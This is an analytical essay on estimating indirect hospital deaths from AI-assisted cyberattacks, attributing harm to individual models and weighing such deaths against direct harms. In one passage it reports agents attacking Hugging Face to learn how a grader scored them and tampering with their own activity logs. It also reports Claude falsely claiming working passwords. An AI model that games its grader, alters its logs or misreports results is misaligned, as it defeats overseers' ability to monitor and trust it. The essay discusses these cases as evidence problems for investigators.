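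The chance that a particular death would not have happened without AI is even smaller. Suppose a Medicare patient was in hospital when an AI-assisted attack began, and died there. With an R of 1.25, there is a 20% chance that the attack needed AI to succeed. The American hospital study implies that the attack caused at most about 28% of deaths among such patients. If the two are independent, the chance that this death depended on AI is their product, at most about 6%.

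### What AI developers can see

Unlike victims, AI developers can read what attackers typed. According to Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, the attacker in the data-extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands, to automate reconnaissance. That is strong evidence that the attacker chose to use Claude, but it is less clear whether they needed AI, because gangs were stealing data and demanding money long before they had it. AI may have allowed one attacker to reach 17 organisations instead of, say, five, but Anthropic's logs can't show how many the same person would have reached without it.

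Some experts thought the disclosure did little to show that AI made catastrophic attacks likely. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead of GovAI pointed out that NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost $10 billion, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said that when people told an AI to break into a network, the results were "not great". He was describing the models of 2025, and a model has since completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Halstead's argument has held up better, but it concerns how much damage attacks do, not how much of that damage is due to AI.

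In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes claimed to have found working passwords when they didn't work. Critics objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account.

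Even if the estimate is right, AI could have done 90% of the work without causing 90% of the harm. If skilled spies could have broken into the same organisations by hand a month later, AI saved them labour and time but wasn't necessary for the break-ins. But if they had too few staff to attempt 30 targets without it, AI may have been necessary for most of the attempts.

OpenAI had an unusually complete record of one attack because its own agents carried it out. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, of two reports on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, hoping to learn how an automatic system graded them. The attack almost certainly would not have happened without AI, since no person had planned it. But about 100 agents had successfully tested a way to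 manipulate the transcripts of their own activity, so investigators who rely on a developer's logs need to know that the model couldn't alter them.

### Missing logs from open-weight models

A developer can search for misuse only on its own servers. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer has no record of what they asked. The attackers' computer might contain a record, but investigators would have to seize the computer before anyone wiped it.

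Published cases are a skewed sample of AI use in cyberattacks. Anthropic looks for misuse and discloses some of it, so Claude appears in them often. A company that never looks will have nothing to disclose, and its model may seem safer than it is. According to the Center for AI Safety, Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model. An assessor who counted only American developers' reports would miss most of that activity.

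Logs from hosted models can also be incomplete. An attacker might use one developer's model to find a flaw, another's to write the malware and a third's to draft the ransom note. Each developer would see only part of the attack, which might look harmless, and none would see whether a hospital lost its systems.

### The hospital outages of autumn 2026

It is unknown whether AI played any part in the attack on the University of New Mexico's health system. On Monday 26 October, employees received an alert to turn off and unplug all desktop computers. The health system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). By Wednesday, the university said all its health facilities were fully working again.

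A new gang called BYOD claimed the attack and then apologised for it, according to *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026). The gang said it hadn't known the devices were used to help patients, and offered the decryption keys for free. It still threatened to keep the stolen data unless people paid $2,500 to have their information destroyed. The university said it had paid no ransom.

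BYOD claimed to have reached 36,000 systems, while officials said the attack affected only end-user devices, not core servers. EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026) reports that the FBI was conducting a forensic analysis. Neither Greig nor EMS1 reports investigators saying anything about AI. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because the analysis had just begun.

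A new gang that didn't realise it was inside a hospital could be novices who relied on a chatbot, or novices who rented ransomware from somebody else. It could also have used an automated tool, with or without AI, that attacked any vulnerable network it found. Forensic analysis might reveal how the gang got in and which programs it ran. To learn whether the gang needed AI, investigators would also have to find out what its members could do without it.

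A few days earlier, an attack had left University Hospitals in Cleveland without critical systems from the weekend into Monday. Greig doesn't mention AI there either. An assessor should record AI's role in both cases as unknown. Recording it as "none" would bias any later estimate downwards. Assuming that 40% or 84% of the harm was AI-assisted would treat a survey answer as evidence about these two hospitals.

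### Other reasons for the rise in attacks

If investigators can't determine AI's role in individual attacks, an assessor might look at the total instead. The security company KELA counted 7,549 ransomware victims in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats*. If AI caused the entire increase, it was responsible for 0.45 / 1.45, or 31%, of the 2025 total. AI's contribution to that year's growth could be larger only if attacks would otherwise have fallen. The 31% excludes any attacks that AI had already added by 2024.

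AI probably didn't cause the entire increase. At the end of 2025, the gang CL0P stole data from many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software. It had used the same approach in four earlier campaigns, starting in 2021, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). CL0P buys a flaw in widely used software, copies as much data as it can before anyone notices, and then threatens each customer separately. One purchase can therefore add many victims to the statistics without any help from AI. CL0P doesn't lock its victims' systems in these campaigns, so these attacks may cause few or no indirect deaths.

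Gangs that rent out ransomware compete for customers by offering better services. In 2025, Qilin introduced in-house legal services and a gang called Global promoted AI chatbots, according to ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*. Both services put more pressure on victims to pay, but only Global's depended on AI.

Falling ransom income could be another cause. In the Semperis survey, 59% of organisations had paid a ransom, down from 78% in 2024. Gangs that earn less from each attack may attack more often to make up the difference. But Semperis changed how it selected organisations this year, so the new sample could explain part of the fall.

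There is a stronger case that AI contributed to an attack when the attack would otherwise have taken too much work to be worthwhile. In July 2026, cyberattacks hit more than 100 American water facilities. The Center for AI Safety reports that the following month, the government's cybersecurity agency warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against critical infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that each wastewater system serves a small area, so attacking them one by one used to take a lot of work for little reward. AI can search for weak equipment and attack many facilities at once.

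This is a plausible argument that the attackers needed AI, but the warning shows only that hackers used it. Automation without AI can also reach many small targets, as WannaCry did when it infected 34 NHS trusts. An investigator would want to know whether the attackers had to adapt to each water facility, which would support the argument, or repeated the same commands at all of them.

### AI on the defenders' side

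Hospitals and other targets also use AI, which makes it harder to say what would have happened "without AI". In the Semperis survey, 49% of respondents said they had successfully used AI to detect or respond to attacks, while 23% said their AI tools had failed. THE Journal notes that these figures aren't a controlled comparison of products. The survey also leaves out any organisation whose AI stopped every attack before it did harm, so it probably understates how much AI helps defenders.

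Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed without AI. Attackers' AI raises this to 125, and defenders' AI stops a fifth of those, which brings the total back to 100. Overall, AI has not changed the number of successful attacks. But if attackers lost their AI and defenders kept theirs, only 80 attacks would succeed. Attackers' AI is therefore responsible for 20 of the 100 successful attacks.

Someone asking whether AI has made hospitals less safe should use the overall change, which is zero here. A developer considering safeguards that block attackers without affecting defenders should use the 20. A developer who used the overall change instead could wrongly conclude that the safeguards would save nobody.

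People disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers currently have the advantage, because they can scan thousands of systems for one weakness while defenders must repair each device separately. Schneier expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, since they can fix a flaw permanently once they find it. These views are compatible, but a hospital with old equipment and few IT staff may wait a long time for the benefits Schneier expects.

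### When another model would have been enough

Chinese state hackers who use AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Center for AI Safety. If AI explains the whole increase, at least half of their current attacks wouldn't have happened without it. The groups mostly choose DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and less likely to refuse malicious requests, though it is less capable than some other models. Some groups have also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully.

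AI as a whole could therefore have a large effect even if each American model has a small one. In a hypothetical example, a group carries out 100 attacks a year without AI, 200 with DeepSeek and 210 with Claude. If it uses Claude, AI accounts for 110 of its 210 attacks, or 52%. Claude itself accounts for only ten, or 5%, because the group would otherwise have used DeepSeek and carried out 200.

The next table applies the same distinction to the survey figures. It starts with 1,000 successful attacks, 40% of which used AI, and keeps R at 1.25. It assumes that attackers used a certain model, X, in 30% of the attacks that needed AI, and that 90% of those attacks would have succeeded with a different model. The 30% and 90% figures are invented.

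| Claim | Attacks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The attackers used AI | 400 |
| The attackers needed AI | 80 |
| The attackers needed AI and used model X | 24 |
| The attackers needed model X in particular | 2 or 3 |

Reporting any of these numbers as "attacks caused by AI" without saying what it covers would be misleading. Someone arguing for restrictions might choose the 400, and the developer of model X might choose the two or three.

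At the extreme, the harm is overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose any of ten models could have enabled a set of attacks that killed 30 people. Removing one model would have saved nobody, because the attackers would have used one of the other nine. Each developer can therefore correctly calculate that its model's marginal risk is zero. These estimates add up to zero, even though removing all ten models would have saved 30 people.

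Adding up separate estimates can also give too high a total. If attackers need one model to find a flaw and a different one to exploit it, removing either model would prevent all 30 deaths, so the two developers would each report 30, for a total of 60. A government considering a rule for the whole industry should therefore estimate the effect of restricting all the models together. Shapley values would divide the deaths among the ten interchangeable models, three to each, but removing one model still wouldn't prevent three deaths. Whether each developer shares the moral responsibility is a separate question.

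Models are rarely perfect substitutes for each other. A gang that loses access to its preferred model may need time to set up another, pay more or settle for worse results. The first model with a dangerous ability also has no substitute until another model has the same ability. If a model enables attacks that kill 30 people a year, and an equally useful open-weight model appears after six months, the first model adds about 15 deaths in total.

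Open-weight models make substitution easier, and also harder to reverse, because a developer can't recall a downloaded model the way it can close an account. The NYU researchers estimated that a complete PromptLock attack cost about $0.70 with a commercial model and that open models would eliminate that expense.

### Data that would settle the matter

Investigators could start by recording AI's role in every ransomware case in a standard format. They would note whether they found AI use, suspected it, looked and found none, or never looked. They would also record the evidence, the stage of the attack where AI was used and the model, if known. Nobody can calculate the share of attacks that used AI without including the cases in which investigators looked and found none.

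Estimating R requires data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, and on far more attacks than any published study has covered. In SaferAI's small-company scenario, 6.4% of attempts succeed without AI. An R of 1.25 would raise this to 8%. Researchers would need about 4,100 attempts with AI and 4,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to compare gangs of similar skill attacking similar targets. Security companies that block attacks for many customers may see enough attempts, but they would have to work out which ones used AI.

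Developers' logs would help show how much AI contributed to an attack if investigators could match them to victims' records. A developer might know that somebody asked its model to search a hospital's network on a certain night, while the hospital knows when its systems failed. A trusted body such as a national cybersecurity agency could compare the two sets of records without publishing patients' or users' data. Developers don't have logs when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, but investigators could recover some of this evidence from computers seized from gangs, which may contain the models and the attackers' requests.

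Researchers could use account bans to test whether attackers need a particular model. When a developer bans a gang, researchers could compare the gang's attacks over the following weeks with those of similar gangs that kept their access. If the banned gang's attacks fell and stayed low, it probably needed that model. If they returned to normal within days, the gang either found a substitute or never needed AI. To tell which, researchers would have to know what the gang used next.

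To study deaths, researchers would also have to link these records to hospital data. They could repeat the American hospital study with each attack marked as AI-assisted, unassisted or unknown, which would show whether AI-assisted attacks cause longer outages or more deaths per attack. If attacks continued at the same rate, collecting as many cases would take another six years, and the AI models would have changed several times by then. Combining data from several countries would be quicker, if their hospitals recorded the same information.

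## Weighing indirect deaths against immediate harms

After estimating how many indirect deaths an AI model would add, an assessor still has to compare them with other harms. For example, the same model might have a small chance of helping someone release a toxin that kills thousands in a day. The simplest way to compare the two is to weigh every expected death equally, whatever its cause. To calculate expected deaths, the assessor multiplies the number of deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then adds the results.

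The philosopher Derek Parfit works through this kind of calculation in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). Suppose an act has a 50% chance of saving 20 people and a 20% chance of killing five. Its expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 lives saved. In another example, floodwater is rising in a mine, and ten men are together in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The third gate is the right choice because each of the others saves only five on average, even though one of those others would certainly have saved all ten.

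These sums are the same regardless of how the people would die. The argument for treating direct and second-order deaths alike is that a patient who dies because a blood test came late loses as much as a similar person who dies from poison.

Hospital outages mostly kill people who are already ill, some of whom might have died within weeks anyway. An assessor can allow for this by counting years of life lost instead of deaths, although many people object to counting an old person's death for less than a young one's. Any such adjustment should depend on the victim rather than on whether the death was direct or indirect, since a child whose ventilator stops in a blackout may lose more years of life than an elderly person killed by a toxin.

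### Discounting twice for uncertainty

People often give less weight to indirect deaths because such deaths are speculative. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of causing 100 indirect deaths, or 10 expected deaths. If an assessor then halves that figure because the deaths may never happen, they count the same uncertainty twice, since the 10% already accounts for it.

A better argument for a discount is that the 10% may itself be wrong. If it came from a few experts whose earlier forecasts were usually several times too high, the assessor should lower it. But this is a correction to the probability, and it can also raise it, since counts of confirmed deaths after blackouts and hospital attacks have tended to be too low. The correction also applies to direct harm, where there may be even fewer past cases to learn from. An assessor who lowers the estimate only for indirect deaths will bias the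 comparison.

### Other people's choices

A developer might argue that the criminals killed the patient, not the company whose model they used. The law has a similar argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law, lawyers first ask whether an act causally contributed to a harm, and then whether some rule limits responsibility for it. One such limit is a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued for a principle of choice, under which a free and deliberate act by a second person usually stops us tracing the harm back to the first. Their principle of abnormality treats unusual events as causes and ordinary ones as background. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that both principles are well founded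 as accounts of how people judge causes.

An attacker's free and deliberate choice weakens the link between an AI developer and a resulting death, whether the attacker disables a hospital's systems or releases a toxin. That is a reason to hold developers less responsible for misuse of every kind, but it gives no reason to rank a hospital death below a poisoning. The later steps in a hospital case don't change this much. A nurse who misses a warning during an outage has not chosen to harm anyone, so her mistake is much less likely than the attack itself to break the causal chain from the developer to the death.

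Even in law, a person can sometimes be responsible for harm that someone else chose to cause. A decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked can be liable for what a thief takes, because the door was meant to be locked to keep thieves out. Safeguards on an AI model are similarly meant to prevent misuse. Many people still think that we have a stronger duty not to kill than to stop others from killing, and on that view a developer could reasonably give misuse less weight than harm it causes itself. The expected-deaths view is easier to defend for a government choosing a policy than for a court assigning blame, because the government mainly wants to know which policy would lead to fewer deaths.

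A forecast already includes the chance that hospitals will protect themselves, as part of the probability that an attack succeeds. Discounting deaths further because hospitals could have prevented them would again be double counting. If a hospital leaves a known flaw open for months, the developer can argue that the hospital should have fixed it, but the patient had no say in how the hospital ran its computers.

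The developer's better reply is that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If hospitals expect AI companies to solve the problem, they may spend less on their own defences. This is a good argument about who should act, and it may well be a reason to spend on hospitals rather than restrict models. But the deaths still count just as much while hospitals remain unprepared.

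### Effects nobody can trace

Every death has further effects that nobody can fully trace. A patient who survives may have a grandchild who starts a war or prevents one. If these remote effects are larger than the death itself, counting the death may seem pointless.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this worry and accepts that we can't know which of two acts will turn out better over all of history. Helping someone across a road changes when many people get home, and so which children they conceive. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't actually cancel out. In a simple model where each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, their combined size tends to grow with the square root of their number.

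The unforeseeable effects of saving a patient cancel in expectation, because for every story in which saving the patient leads to a war, there is an equally plausible one in which letting the patient die does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it should not affect our decisions. *The Cluelessness Objection* makes the same point about saving a child, which still has an expected value of one life saved despite our ignorance of the distant future.

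The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which says we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring one over another. In its general form, that principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, we could assign a probability of one half each to "red" and "not red", or one tenth to each of ten colours, which gives red two different probabilities. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle fails, and that we can still use a restricted version where each story has an exact mirror image.

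Complex cluelessness is harder. It arises when there are real reasons to think one act's remote effects would be better than another's, real reasons to think they would be worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good.

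Decisions about AI models can have this structure. Restricting a model might establish a habit of caution among developers, but it might also push criminals towards open-weight models that nobody monitors and deprive hospitals of help with their defences. These effects don't simply cancel, because they aren't equal and opposite.

Complex cluelessness makes both kinds of harm harder to assess, and doesn't clearly favour preventing either. Someone who wants to discount indirect deaths could argue that longer causal chains leave more room for such opposing effects. For example, one hospital's outage might prompt a hundred others to buy better backups, and so save more patients than it killed. But a toxin attack would also lead governments to improve their defences. This conclusion about cluelessness also holds if Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, is right that Greaves's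 distinction fails and the problem is worse than she believes.

In practice, an assessor can follow an attack's effects for as long as there is evidence about whether they are harmful or beneficial. That clearly includes the deaths of patients in an attacked hospital, but not the effects on their grandchildren's careers.

### Tiny risks and deaths with too many causes

AI's contribution to any one indirect death is often tiny. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a laboratory delays test results for 200,000 patients and raises each patient's risk of dying by 1 in 20,000. The attack adds 10 expected deaths, though no patient or doctor could notice the increase in risk.

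In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argues against ignoring harms like this. One mistake is to disregard a very small chance even when it affects a great many people, and another is to disregard effects too small to perceive. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable. One of them relies on the idea that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice. That dispute has little bearing on the laboratory case because, although the change in each patient's risk is too small to notice, the 10 deaths are not.

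Parfit also rejects what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which gives each contributor an equal part of the result. In the earlier example of 30 deaths that any of ten AI models could have enabled, this view makes each developer responsible for three deaths. Parfit thinks we should instead ask what difference each act made, and in this example no single developer's act made a difference.

In 1984 he thought this excused people too easily. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference alone. By 1988 he no longer thought this argument was needed, and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He still accepted that a group can do worse than it could have done even when each member does the best they can, given how the others act. But individuals make the decisions, so he thought each person need only predict what the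 others will do and choose the act with the greatest expected value.

This later view is more demanding than it sounds, because developers can't be sure what their competitors will do. If one developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the other nine will restrict their models, restricting its own saves an expected 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 lives. The benefit is larger if its decision also makes the others more likely to restrict theirs. A rule or agreement that covers all ten would save all 30 lives, so a developer that can help bring one about has a stronger reason to do that than to act alone.

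### Named victims and statistical ones

Direct harms attract concern largely because their victims are identifiable. The economist Thomas Schelling described this effect in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), using an example much like a hospital outage. He wrote that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but few will care if they hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and "cause a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths".

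There are serious arguments for favouring the girl. She faces a very high risk, while each person in Massachusetts faces a very low one, and some philosophers think we should help whoever has most to lose. A society that let named people die while it lowered its overall death rate might also lose something valuable, such as people's trust that others will rescue them. But some particular people will die in the declining hospitals too, and they differ from the girl mainly in that nobody yet knows who they are.

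The distinction between identifiable and statistical victims matters less than it seems for decisions about an AI model, because before release the victims of a future toxin attack are as statistical as those of a future outage. They differ only after the attack or outage, when reporters can name the people who were poisoned but a hospital may be unable to tell which of its patients would have lived. An assessor who gives direct deaths more weight before release may just be responding to the news coverage they imagine. Some victims of outages, such as people on home ventilators or dialysis, are easier to identify in advance than victims of a toxin attack.

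### Knock-on deaths in the law of war

Military lawyers have had to decide whether a commander planning an attack must count indirect deaths. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" expected.

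In *The Principle of Proportionality*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that a commander must consider a cyberattack's foreseeable indirect harm, or "reverberating effects", as well as its direct harm. Whether harm is foreseeable depends on what a "reasonable commander" would expect from the available information, including advice from technical experts. The ICRC also counts the loss of a computer system's function as harm, even if the attack doesn't physically damage the system.

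The Tallinn Manual, an international expert guide to how the law applies to cyber operations, also includes indirect effects that planners should expect, but not inconvenience, stress or fear. In an example from *Proportionality*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, a commander expects an attack on a power grid to kill patients in a hospital emergency ward. The proportionality assessment must include those deaths. Most military manuals don't limit the assessment to direct harm. CCDCOE identifies an American exception, although it also lists the United States among the states that have said foreseeable indirect effects count.

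In the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025), Robert Kolb, a law professor at the University of Geneva, suggests checking four things in harder cases: whether the harm would be excessive, whether it is foreseeable, whether someone could replace or repair what was lost, and how probable the harm is. In one of his examples, an army destroys a power station that supplies three huge hospitals. Their batteries last a few hours, repairs will take weeks, and other hospitals can't take all the patients. The deaths there clearly matter to the legal assessment, but they would matter less if another station could supply the power.

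These questions are also useful for AI misuse, particularly the one about replacement, which is a large part of the difference between a nuisance and a lethal outage. But the law of war is only an analogy, because it applies to armed conflict and not to ransomware gangs in peacetime. It also differs from a count of expected deaths in at least three ways.

The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict treats harms and benefits differently. Foreseeable harm counts even if it is indirect, but the ICRC says that a military advantage must be direct and that commanders should disregard remote or speculative advantages. A developer who copied this rule would count deaths from AI-enabled outages but ignore the patients whom AI-assisted defenders might save. That may be a sensible precaution when people want to justify killing, but it would distort a decision about a tool that can be used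 for both attack and defense.

The law can also leave out remote risks. Kolb describes a commander who bombs a target near a laboratory that holds dangerous viruses, after taking precautions that make a release very unlikely. The law would not treat a resulting epidemic as "expected", however many people it might kill. Kolb adds that the commander could still call off the attack as a matter of policy because the harm would be so grave.

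Finally, no formula determines whether civilian harm is "excessive." According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians isn't automatically unlawful. The article also finds no basis in current law for adding up civilian harm across separate attacks, a limit similar to the single-incident rule in California and New York.

### Why a fixed ratio of indirect to direct deaths fails

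Researchers can also estimate a war's indirect deaths by a tempting shortcut, multiplying the direct deaths by an assumed ratio. In July 2024, Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024), in *Counting the dead in Gaza*, assumed four indirect deaths for each of the 37,396 deaths then reported in Gaza, for a total of about 187,000 direct and indirect deaths. They wrote that a toll of up to 186,000 was "not implausible". They called the ratio conservative because indirect deaths in recent conflicts had ranged from three to 15 times the direct ones.

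According to The National's *Counting the true cost of war from Gaza to Ukraine* (2024), Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, objected that the ratio of four came from a table of only 13 conflicts, a tiny fraction of recent wars. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) later tested the ratio in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. They surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza and asked what had happened to each member since the day before the war. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (95% interval 63,600 to 86,800) and 16,300 non-violent deaths, of which 8,540 (4,540 to 12,500) were above the number expected without the war.

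| Conflict | Indirect deaths per direct death |
|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 |
| Gaza, to January 2025 | 0.11 |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.49 |
| Ratio assumed in the 2024 letter | 4 |

The ratios for Kosovo and Yemen follow from figures that Spagat and colleagues cite. At four indirect deaths per direct death, Gaza would have had about 300,000 indirect deaths by January 2025, about 35 times the survey's estimate.

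The comparison is a little unfair to the letter, whose estimate included deaths in the months and years still to come. The survey team could not enter the north of Gaza or Rafah, so it interviewed people displaced from those areas instead. Conditions became much worse after the survey, with famine declared in Gaza City in August 2025, and Spagat and colleagues think the ratio has probably risen. The ratio can change within a single war, which is another reason not to use a fixed number.

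Reports from the worst-affected groups can mislead, because even a disaster for one group of patients can be a small part of the total deaths. One study found that about 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients had died or left. If there were 1,000 to 2,000 such patients before the war, that would be 400 to 800 deaths even if none of them had left.

Multiplying direct deaths by a fixed ratio is an unsound way to estimate indirect deaths from cyberattacks. The Synnovis attack had no known direct deaths, so a multiplier of four would give an estimate of zero indirect deaths. At the other extreme, Kolb cites an estimate that attacks on Iraq's electricity system in 1991 led to about 70,000 civilian deaths through failures of healthcare and sanitation. If the strikes themselves had killed 100 people (an invented figure), the ratio would be 700 to one. Iraq had also just lost a war and was under sanctions,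 so it is hard to know how many of those deaths were due to the loss of power. An assessor should start from the number of people who lost a service and for how long, then ask what they needed it for.

### Putting a price on a death

Governments often convert deaths to money so that they can compare them with financial losses or the cost of a safeguard. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life would be $13.7 million. The US Department of Transportation used this figure for 2024, and other American agencies use somewhat different ones.

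The figure estimates how much a society might reasonably spend to prevent one death among many people who each face a slight risk. It doesn't measure what a person is worth or what anyone would accept in return for certain death. The figure suits a forecast of hospital deaths fairly well, since nobody knows beforehand who will die.

Converting deaths to dollars can show how much a dollar estimate leaves out. In GovAI's scenario of a blackout that does $100 billion of damage, the New York death rate implied 4,000 to 8,000 deaths. At $13.7 million each, those deaths add $55 billion to $110 billion, so an estimate that excludes them could miss up to about half the harm. The conversion also makes odd thresholds easier to spot by showing what value they place on a death. For example, a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million per death, which is roughly comparable to the official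 $13.7 million.

The main danger is counting a death twice. Suppose an attack on a hospital costs $20 million: $12 million to restore the computers, $3 million in lost revenue and $5 million that the hospital pays to the family of a patient who died. Adding $13.7 million for the death gives $33.7 million. But the payment to the family is compensation for the same death, so the total should be $28.7 million. The same problem arises if an economist has already included the patient's lost future earnings, because the $13.7 million is based on what people will pay for safety, and they take their earnings into account when they decide that. Before adding anything for deaths, an assessor needs to check what the economic estimate already includes.

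### Five expected deaths against six

The following comparison uses invented numbers. An AI model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that directly kills 50,000 people. Attacks on hospitals also cause 40 indirect deaths a year, 15% of which are attributable to AI.

- Direct: 50,000 / 10,000 = 5 expected deaths a year.
- Indirect: 40 × 0.15 = 6 expected deaths a year.

If every expected death counts the same, the indirect harm is slightly worse, but people would experience the two harms very differently. Over ten years, AI would cause about 60 additional deaths through hospital attacks, while there would be a 99.9% chance that the direct attack never happened.

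Counting years of life lost instead of deaths reverses the order. If the hospital patients would have lived another five years on average and the victims of the direct attack another 40, the indirect deaths account for 30 lost years of life annually and the direct deaths for 200.

**Aversion to catastrophe** also favours preventing the direct attack. Some people think that 50,000 deaths at once are worse than 50,000 separate deaths. One way to express this is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above one. With a power of 1.1, the direct attack scores 50,000^1.1 / 10,000, or about 15, while six separate hospital deaths still score 6. A power of only 1.02 is enough to give the direct attack the higher score.

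The best argument for this is that a huge disaster does further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or starting a war. But an assessor who can estimate those extra deaths should add them to the 50,000 and leave the weight unchanged. Any extra weight would then reflect only a preference about the size of the event, and would imply that each victim of the disaster counts nearly three times as much as a patient who dies alone, which is hard to justify to the patient.

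**Weak evidence** matters more than either adjustment, because the uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than the difference between five and six expected deaths. Nobody has seen an attack like the direct one, so its probability could easily be ten times higher or lower, which gives anything from 0.5 to 50 expected deaths. For the indirect estimate, if the 40 deaths could be anywhere from 13 to 71, in line with the interval in the American hospital study, and AI's share anywhere from 5% to 25%, the range is from under 1 to about 18.

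Weak evidence can raise the direct estimate. Suppose the assessor thinks that probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right. Their average is 0.00037, which gives 18.5 expected deaths, compared with 5 if the assessor used 1 in 10,000 alone. The increase occurs because the highest probability accounts for most of the average. A sceptic would reply that 1 in 1,000 is included only because no one can rule it out, and that the same method could make any imagined disaster look urgent.

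Greaves discusses an alternative for cases where the evidence doesn't support any single probability. The assessor keeps the whole set of reasonable probabilities without averaging them. On the most permissive rule she considers, a choice is acceptable unless some other choice is better on every probability in the set. Here some of the probabilities make the direct attack worse and others make the indirect deaths worse, so an assessor could defensibly put either first. This doesn't help much with the decision, and comparing what each response would achieve is often more useful.

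### Withholding the model, restricting access or paying for backups

Suppose the developer can withhold the model, restrict access to approved users such as hospitals and security companies, or release it and help to pay for hospital backups. These include offline copies of patient records, spare laboratory capacity and regular practice with paper charts. The model also helps defenders, who would lose some or all of that help under the first two options. These figures are invented as well:

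| Expected deaths a year | Withhold | Restrict access | Fund backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths prevented | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Indirect deaths prevented | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Deaths added because defenders lose help | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Net deaths prevented | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Withholding the model prevents only three of the six indirect deaths due to AI, because some gangs would switch to other models. Backups prevent ten of the 40 deaths from all hospital attacks, more than the six due to AI, because they protect patients whether or not the attackers used AI. The developer therefore doesn't need to settle what fraction of the deaths is attributable to AI before paying for backups.

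The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Net deaths prevented a year | Withhold | Restrict access | Fund backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Each direct death counts three times | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Direct attack ten times likelier | 39 | 31 | 10 |
| Direct attack ten times less likely | −0.6 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Model helps defenders twice as much | −1 | 3 | 10 |
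| Backups prevent 5% of deaths, not 25% | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Withholding is the best option if the direct attack is much more likely than the central estimate, but it does more harm than good if the attack is much less likely or if defenders benefit more. Restricting access is rarely the best option, but it prevents some deaths in every row. Backups do well under most assumptions, like the third gate in Parfit's mine, although they do nothing about the direct attack. The 25% figure for backups is weakly supported, because the American hospital study didn't measure how many deaths better preparation would prevent.

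Costs can change the choice again. Suppose backups cost $30 million a year, restricting access costs $40 million, and withholding the model costs its users $300 million in lost benefits. Under the original assumptions, backups cost $3 million per death prevented, restrictions $10 million and withholding $100 million, so only the first two cost less than $13.7 million. If the direct attack is ten times likelier, withholding costs under $8 million per death prevented, which looks worthwhile. But it prevents only eight more deaths than restricting access and costs $260 million more, or $32.5 million for each extra death prevented. A developer should therefore compare each option with the next cheapest one as well as with doing nothing.

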